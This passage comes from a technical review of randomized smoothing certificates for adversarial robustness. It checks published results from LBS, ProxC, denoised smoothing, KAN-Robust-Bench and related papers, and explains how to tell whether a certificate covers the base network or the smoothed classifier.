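6. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from that count and insert it into Cohen and colleagues' radius formula.

Step 4 gives each class k a parameter

a_k = (1/s_k²) (1 − 2/K + (e^μ_k / K²) Σ_l e^−μ_l),

where K is the number of classes, μ_k is the mean of class k's score and s_k² is its variance. The class with the largest parameter becomes the label. If the variances are equal, this is the class with the highest score on the clean image, which is f(x).

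Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less time than running a network. LBS needed 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it cut the time for one compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The paper claims that LBS preserves the formal guarantees of randomized smoothing and does not need noise training. The next table gives its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

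| Radius | Sampling, ordinary training | LBS, ordinary training | Sampling, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 83.4% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% | 41.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 21.8% |

### Why the two results cannot describe the same classifier

The first two columns of results are both meant to describe the smoothed version of an ordinarily trained ResNet-110. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.977, so if the LBS figures were right, f would return the correct class on at least 97.7% of noisy copies for 75.2% of the test images.

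With 100,000 copies, sampling gives a lower bound of about 0.975 on a share of 0.977, far above the 0.841 needed for a radius of 0.5. Sampling should therefore certify almost all of these images at radius 0.5, but it certified only 0.8%. Random error cannot explain a gap of more than 74 points when each certificate fails with probability 0.001. Unless the two experiments used different networks or noise, LBS is not computing g's probabilities.

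The effect of noise training supports the same conclusion. Noise training raises the certified accuracy found by sampling at every radius in the table, so it should do the same for an accurate estimate of g. With LBS, a noise-trained network instead had somewhat lower certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to larger variance in the scores and a poorer fit of the approximation.

A likely explanation is that LBS mostly describes f near the clean image. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies roughly 90% of clean images correctly, close to the 85.4%. Replacing φ with a straight line also makes the scores linear in the input, and for a two-class linear network the certified radius is the distance to the decision boundary. LBS therefore approximately measures the distance from x to the boundary f would have if its slopes at x stayed the same everywhere. That distance may be informative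 about f, but it is not a certificate for f either, because the real boundary can curve towards x.

### What the LBS error theorem covers

The paper proves a theorem about the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, by

C‖Σ‖ + a term of order ‖Σ‖^(3/2),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores and C depends on their means. The theorem assumes that Σ is small, that the function turning scores into probabilities has bounded first and second derivatives, and that both distributions have smooth densities near the mean. Under these assumptions, replacing the Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution changes little when the scores vary little.

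The theorem assumes the scores are Gaussian, so it does not bound the error of the straight-line approximation in step 2. That step assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7.

The earlier CIFAR-10 counterexample shows how large this error can be. Let A's score be 0 everywhere, and let B's score be 4 minus the squared distance from x, so f returns B within distance 2 of x and A beyond it. B's score has slope zero at x, so the straight-line approximation gives 4 for every noisy copy. B's actual score on a noisy copy is about 4 − 768 = −764.

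Suppose uncertainty about W gives each score a variance of 0.01. The formula then produces parameters of about 1,390 for B and 25 for A. B has the larger probability in practically every draw, so LBS certifies B with a radius of about 1.9. Direct sampling certifies A with the same radius. Since g does return A, LBS returns the wrong class for g, even though the scores vary little and the theorem's assumptions hold.

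The confidence interval in step 6 covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. More draws bring the estimate closer to the Dirichlet distribution's probability for the leading class, not to p_A.

The radius doesn't account even for the error that the theorem bounds. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of D changes the probability of any event by at most √(D/2), so if the divergence were at most 0.0002, subtracting 0.01 from the estimate would cover this error. The algorithm subtracts nothing, and the paper gives no numerical value for C. The proof also chooses the Dirichlet parameters by matching means and covariances, whereas the algorithm uses the formula above, which ignores correlations between the scores.

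RRISE's calibration could in principle correct LBS's overestimates, but the published figures suggest that it would leave only very small radii. LBS gives the correct class a probability of 0.977 or more on 75.2% of images, while sampling finds a majority for the correct class on only about 8.4%. LBS therefore overestimates by 0.46 or more on at least two thirds of images. An offset covering 75% of the errors would have to be at least 0.46, and subtracting it would leave no image with a radius above about 0.05.

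### ProxC and a limit on false approvals

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes ProxC and states that its guarantee is weaker than that of randomized smoothing. The deployer chooses one radius r in advance, rather than having ProxC estimate a radius for each image. A low-compute test, called the proxy, then approves or rejects each answer at that radius.

To answer a query, the service takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label. It then draws one more noisy copy and approves the label if f's confidence in it exceeds a threshold λ. The guarantee limits how often the proxy approves a label that an adversary has changed:

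P(the perturbation changes the label and the proxy approves it) ≤ α.

Here α is a tolerated error rate, 5% in the main experiments. The probability is an average over clean images, calibration sets and noise, and it holds for any perturbation of length up to r.

Calibration sets λ using a few hundred unlabelled images:

1. Run the ordinary sampling certificate on each calibration image at radius r.
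2. Set aside the images it certifies, because no perturbation within r changes their label.
3. Draw one noisy copy of each remaining image and record f's confidence in the label.
4. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of these uncertified images.

The limit in step 4 has to be stricter than α because an adversary can also raise the chance of approval. The proxy adds Gaussian noise to its input, so the earlier upper bound on a class's share under perturbation also limits the chance of approval. Calibration therefore aims for

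α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, α_r is 0.027. The rule counts one imaginary failure to allow for the new image, so with 500 calibration images, (m + 1)/501 must not exceed 0.027, and the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified images. At r = 0.5, α_r falls to 0.004 and the proxy may approve only one. At r = 0.75, the proxy would need about 1,200 calibration images before it could approve anything.

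This calibration covers perturbed queries, unlike RRISE's. Only the clean image has to resemble the calibration images, because the smoothing bound accounts for the adversary's changes to it.

The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. Sampling used 2,000 copies, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. A false approval here is an approval of an image that sampling did not certify.

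| Radius | Certified by sampling | Approved by ProxC | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |

The approval step takes one pass instead of 1,950. With the vote for the label included, a query takes 51 passes instead of 2,000, a 39-fold saving. A deployer can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an answer. At radius 0.14, this raises the share of approved images to 72.35% but takes 829 passes on average. The combined system still has only the average guarantee, because it accepts the proxy's approvals without checking them.

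### What an average guarantee leaves open

The 5% limit applies to all images, but users rely on the approved ones. If the proxy approves 56.11% of images, up to 8.9% of the approved labels (5/56.11) could be wrong under attack without breaking the guarantee.

Errors can also concentrate in particular classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer images would have failed certification by sampling, compared with only about 4% of the approved ship and horse images. An adversary who can choose which images to attack can look for the weak ones. The paper suggests ProxC for uses that tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

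There is also a smaller gap, because the proof requires a certificate for the function that supplies the label. The sampling certificate covers g, but the label comes from a vote of 50 copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, that vote can return another class, even though calibration treated the image as safe.

A variant called ProxC-A uses neither the vote nor the sampling certificate. It takes the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so a query needs one pass. During calibration, it compares f's answer on a noisy copy with f(x), the network's answer on the clean image. The guarantee limits how often the service approves an answer that differs from f(x), so the reference is the base network, not g. The guarantee still covers a randomized procedure, not f run without noise. On perturbed CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, ProxC-A approved 28.8% and ProxC approved 27.8%.

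A deployer who wants a guarantee on every individual image from a single pass needs a network with its own certificate. ProxC's comparison lists 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 on ImageNet for LipNeXt-2B, a network designed for Lipschitz certification. ProxC reaches 48.53%, but with an average guarantee and 51 passes. LipNeXt-2B's certificate covers the network that the service runs, and it does not depend on calibration images or on noise that the adversary cannot predict.

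## Checking a claim that a model is certifiably robust

A claim that a model is certifiably robust can combine results from several functions that share the same weights. The certificate may apply to the smoothed classifier g, the accuracy may be measured on the base network f, and the attack results may come from a vote over a few noisy copies of the input, while the service runs a fourth function. The claim can then be false for the deployed system even if every figure is correct.

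### A procedure for reading a claim

1. Identify four functions: the one the proof covers, the one whose accuracy the authors measured, the one they attacked and the one that runs in deployment.
2. For each, write down the noise distribution, σ and the scale it refers to, the number of noisy copies and α.
3. For the certificate and the attack, write down how each measures the size of a perturbation.
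4. Compare the entries, and treat a missing value as unknown, not as a match.
5. Check that the reported radii are possible with the stated number of copies.

The certificate does not cover a deployed function that has different weights, a different σ or no noise. If only the number of noisy copies differs, the certificate still covers g, but the deployed vote may fail to return g's answer more often than the tested vote did. Results from attacks on a different function neither support nor contradict the certificate.

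The check in step 5 takes one line of arithmetic. When all n copies agree, the largest radius CERTIFY can report is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55σ | 0.14 |
| 64 | 1.27σ | 0.32 |
| 200 | 1.83σ | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Readers can practise on the summary table of ImageNet results in Cohen and colleagues' paper, which lists the noise level that did best at each radius. At radius 0.5, this is σ = 0.25, which gives a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy without attack of 67%. At radius 1.0, it is σ = 0.5, which gives 37% and 57%.

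The table's 67% accuracy and its 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 belong to different classifiers, so a summary that attributes both to one classifier would be wrong. The 67% is for σ = 0.25, where 100,000 noisy copies of an image cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

The summary table's entry for radius 2.0 fails the check in step 5. It lists σ = 0.5 and a certified accuracy of 19%, but the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.9. The paper's detailed results give 0% for that combination, so the 0.5 is probably a misprint for 1.0.

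### "New classifier", "existing classifier" and "for free"

Cohen and colleagues are careful to claim certified robustness only for the smoothed classifier. They present smoothing as a way to find "robust classifiers that are not neural networks", and their abstract describes turning a classifier into "a new classifier that is certifiably robust". The 49% certified accuracy in the abstract is for "an ImageNet classifier" that they obtained by smoothing. Shortening this to "a ResNet-50 with 49% certified accuracy" changes the claim, because the ResNet-50 is only the base network.

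In a Microsoft Research post, Salman and colleagues write that denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of a classifier and smooths the pair, can "make existing pretrained classifiers provably robust". Read literally, this attributes the certificate to the pretrained classifier instead of the smoothed one. The rest of the post is accurate. They define f and g separately, list the steps of the vote and ask whether one can generate a provably robust classifier *from* pretrained ones. Their opening animation labels a direct call to an image classification service "no robustness guaranteed" and shows a certified radius only after the noisy copies, the denoiser and the vote.

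The same sentence in the post ends with "without custom training". This is true of the classifier, but the denoiser does need training.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, so a deployer doesn't have to train either. The certificate covers the smoothed pair, though the title doesn't specify this. Some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results did require training, because they used a fine-tuned classifier. The method also takes more computation per query. Each noisy copy passes through both networks, so a vote over 100 copies takes 200 passes, where the classifier alone would take one.

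### When "the model" means the whole procedure

"The model is certifiably robust" is loose wording, but it can reasonably refer to the whole procedure of adding noise to copies of the input, running f on each copy and taking a vote. Engineers often use "the model" for everything between the input and the answer, including resizing, normalization and any averaging over several passes. Few readers would object to calling an ensemble a model, and a smoothed classifier resembles an ensemble whose members see different noise.

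If "the model" means the smoothed classifier g, the claim is correct when the deployed system runs the smoothing procedure. It still needs the usual allowance for sampling error, because the certificate covers g, while the system estimates g's output by a vote over noisy samples. A paper can therefore write "the model" throughout if it defines the term once as the smoothed classifier and reports accuracy for that classifier.

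The claim no longer holds when the weights are used without the smoothing procedure. A downloadable weights file normally contains only the base network f. If the file is described as certifiably robust, someone who loads it and calls the network once will get an answer with no certificate, even though the description was accurate for the system originally tested. The same happens when an engineer removes the vote to reduce delay but keeps the old documentation.

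### Noise-augmented training under the name of smoothing

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that identify a radio signal's modulation, the way it encodes data. An adversary transmits a second signal to make the network misidentify the modulation of the first. The abstract presents a certified defence based on randomized smoothing "that augments training data with noise", and the body defines smoothing in the same way. Both passages describe noise-augmented training, which gives the base network f no certificate.

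The accuracy curves in the paper compare networks trained with different amounts of noise. The paper doesn't describe taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, so the curves are empirical results for the base network f. Training with small amounts of noise (σ = 0.001 or 0.005) raised accuracy under attack at every attack strength tested. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to having too little training data for the size of the network.

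In a short final part of the paper, however, Kim and colleagues do take a real vote. They draw 20 noisy copies of a received signal at σ = 0.001 and apply the test from PREDICT at 95% confidence. In one example the predictions split 14 to 6 and the procedure abstains. In another, all 20 predictions are correct, and they describe the defence as certified with 95% confidence.

That confidence means that the vote probably returned g's class for the signal the receiver got, which the adversary had already altered. It does not give a radius, and the paper reports none. A unanimous vote of twenty copies could support a radius of at most about 1.08σ, or 0.0011, at this confidence level. The paper measures the adversary's power relative to the channel noise, so a reader would have to convert between the two scales to find out whether that radius covers any of the attacks.

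### Certificates credited to an architecture

In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) compare three image classifiers based on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection instead of using a fixed activation function. They define f and g correctly in the methods section. Their results table then lists certified accuracy by architecture, and they conclude that the choice of architecture can directly affect certified robustness.

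This is defensible as shorthand. The base network determines p_A, so a different architecture can change the certificate. But the three networks were also trained differently. KANICE trained for 200 epochs and PoolKANNeXt for 30, at different learning rates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture. The certificates also do not cover a single run of any of the three networks.

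The radii are a more serious problem. The paper reports σ = 0.25 and 64 noisy copies for every model. At α = 0.001, these settings allow a radius of at most 0.32, yet the average radii in the table range from 0.46 to 1.18. A radius of 1.18 would require almost 6 million noisy copies, all classified the same way.

Meymani and Razavi-Far may have used more copies for the certificates, or measured the radius on a different scale from σ. They may also have put the raw vote shares into the formula without a confidence bound, since the paper defines the class probabilities as raw shares and gives no confidence level. If 63 of 64 copies agree, the raw share gives a radius of 0.54, while CERTIFY's lower bound gives 0.28. Without more detail, a reader should treat these radii as estimates, not certificates.

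Meymani and Razavi-Far compute the perturbations from the gradients of f and then measure the accuracy of the vote, which tests whether attacks on f carry over to the vote. A direct attack on the vote could lower its accuracy further. The results also don't show how accurate the noise-trained network would be under attack if run alone.

The table and the attack also use the same number for very different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed PoolKANNeXt has 79.8% certified accuracy at 8/255 but only about 11.5% accuracy under a PGD attack of size 8/255. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two sizes are measured in different norms. The certificate covers changes with an L2 length of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attack limits only the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm), so it can change all 3,072 colour values by 0.031 each. Such a change can have an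 L2 length of 1.74, which is 55 times larger than the certificate covers.

### An attack test with fewer copies than the certificate

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies large language models that read a description of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. It adds noise only to the features an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes. Applied to this paper, the procedure gives:

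| Role | What ran | Noisy copies | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Smoothed classifier g | 20 to choose the class, 200 for the radius | L2 length, controllable features only |
| Tested for accuracy | Vote from the certification run | As above | None |
| Attacked | Majority vote | 20 | Up to 0.05 or 0.15 in each controllable feature |
| Deployed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

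The certificate and the attack test both use noise at σ = 0.25, so they concern the same g. The difference in the number of noisy copies affects how reliably the vote returns g's answer. If an adversary moves an input with a certified radius of 0.25 by 0.187, f may give the certified class on as few as 60% of noisy copies. At that rate, with a single rival class, a vote of 20 copies is wrong about 19% of the time and a vote of 200 about 0.2%. The attack results therefore describe a weaker defence than a 200-copy vote.

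The paper also describes the attack test as a consistency check, not a replacement for the guarantee. It notes that the attack uses the L∞ norm while the certificate uses L2, and that the two percentages have different denominators. In one comparison, the vote resisted 91.4% of attacks and certified accuracy was 67.5%, a gap of about 24 points. But the attack figure counts only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. The smoothed classifier was right on about 79% of inputs, so the comparable figure is roughly 0.79 × 91.4%, or 72%, which reduces the gap to about 5 points.

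The paper also converts a per-feature limit into an L2 radius: changing each of 14 features by up to 0.05 gives an L2 length of at most 0.05 × √14 = 0.187. One model's certified accuracy is 76.2% at radius 0.05 and 69.4% at radius 0.187, so only the 69.4% figure covers an attacker who can change every controllable feature by 0.05. A certificate computed from 20 copies could not reach 0.187, since its largest possible radius is 0.14.

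The paper mixes the two functions in one place. Its stated goal is to certify that g(x + δ) = f(x), but the theorem proves that g(x + δ) = g(x). To certify the first equation, the service would also have to run f on the clean input and confirm that f(x) = g(x). The paper is more precise about preprocessing, where it clips noisy values to their valid range, counts this step as part of the base classifier, and applies the theorem to the combination.

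The paper describes 200 passes per query as too slow for real-time use. An operator who needs immediate answers would have to run the language model once or use a smaller vote, and should not quote the certified accuracy for a single run.

### Why mixed tables need a label

For randomized smoothing, a figure in a "certified accuracy" column describes the smoothed classifier, not the base network named in that row. A reader could reasonably assume it describes the network because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the certified classifier in most work on certified robustness is a neural network.

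*KAN-Robust-Bench* defines two certified accuracies whose names differ only in a subscript, one for smoothing and one for interval bound propagation, a form of network verification. The smoothing version covers the smoothed classifier g against L2 perturbations, with a chance of sampling error, while the interval version covers the base network f against L∞ perturbations, with no sampling error. Meymani and Razavi-Far report certified results only for smoothing, but their attack tables list results for f and g together. On CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack, KANICE scores 38.7% with adversarial training and 34.6% with smoothing. The adversarially trained network makes each prediction in one pass, while the smoothed classifier uses 64.

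An unlabelled table can lead deployers to wrongly choose or reject smoothing. A deployer who can run only one forward pass per input may choose smoothing for its high certified accuracy and then run the base network f, which has no certificate. Another may reject smoothing because an ordinary network scores slightly higher, without noticing that this score was measured with an attack and is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

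A results table with a column naming the classifier each result covers would prevent most of this confusion. Other useful columns are the norm, the failure probability, and separate counts of the passes needed to answer a query and to certify one. *Position* also calls for comparisons that include computing time and memory. It cites VNN-COMP, a competition that runs network verification tools in a shared computing environment, as proof that such comparisons are possible. VNN-COMP does not cover smoothing, so it does not provide a common table for the base network f and the smoothed classifier g.

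### What readers expect from a certificate

A claim that correctly attributes the certificate to the smoothed classifier can still mislead people who expect too much from the word "certified". An adversarial image can have its own certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong prediction stays the same within the certified radius. *Position* argues that researchers usually present a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input is unaltered and correctly classified.

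The paper illustrates this with a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. At σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every input a certified radius of 0.34, although the classifier is useless.

*Position* warns that deployers who trust such guarantees may neglect other security measures, and that certificates may then amount to "security theater". Publishing the radius can also help an attacker by showing which perturbations are too small to work. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This advice applies to any service that would return a radius with each answer.

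*Position* also addresses the objection that partial protection is better than none. It agrees, but argues that presenting partial protection as a guarantee encourages complacency. To a second objection, that certification research is written for specialists, who know its limits, it replies that specialists pass the results on to people who do not know them.

The argument about perception is plausible, but the paper does not study how people interpret certificates. The argument relies partly on an analogy with differential privacy, where researchers have begun to study how explanations affect users' expectations. The paper also goes too far in concluding that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently gives. A certified radius larger than the adversary's limit shows that g gives the received input and the original the same class,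 as the paper acknowledges. Certified accuracy on a test set is also a lower bound on g's accuracy under attack on that set, apart from sampling error.

Both uses depend on knowing the adversary's limit, the norm and which classifier runs. *Position* focuses on the first two and on whether the answer is right. Confusing the base network f with the smoothed classifier g is a separate mistake. It can leave a deployer with no guarantee even when the answer is right and the adversary stays within the radius.

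### Three claims rewritten

| Loose claim | Exact claim |
|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing makes existing classifiers provably robust. | Putting a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and taking a majority vote over noisy copies gives a new classifier. The new classifier has an L2 certificate at inputs where the vote is clear enough. The existing classifier has no certificate when it runs alone. |
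| PoolKANNeXt has the strongest certified robustness on CIFAR-10. | Among three smoothed classifiers with noise-trained KANs as base networks and σ = 0.25, the one based on PoolKANNeXt had the highest reported certified accuracy, 79.8% at L2 radius 0.031. The confidence level is not stated, and the stated 64 copies cannot support the average radius of 1.18. |
| An intrusion detector based on a language model has 55–100% certified accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.05. | With σ = 0.25, 220 noisy copies per input and α = 0.001, the smoothed classifiers were correct and certified on 55% to 100% of inputs in class-balanced samples from two of three datasets. The certificate covers changes of up to 0.05 in each feature the attacker controls directly. It does not cover the language model run once. |
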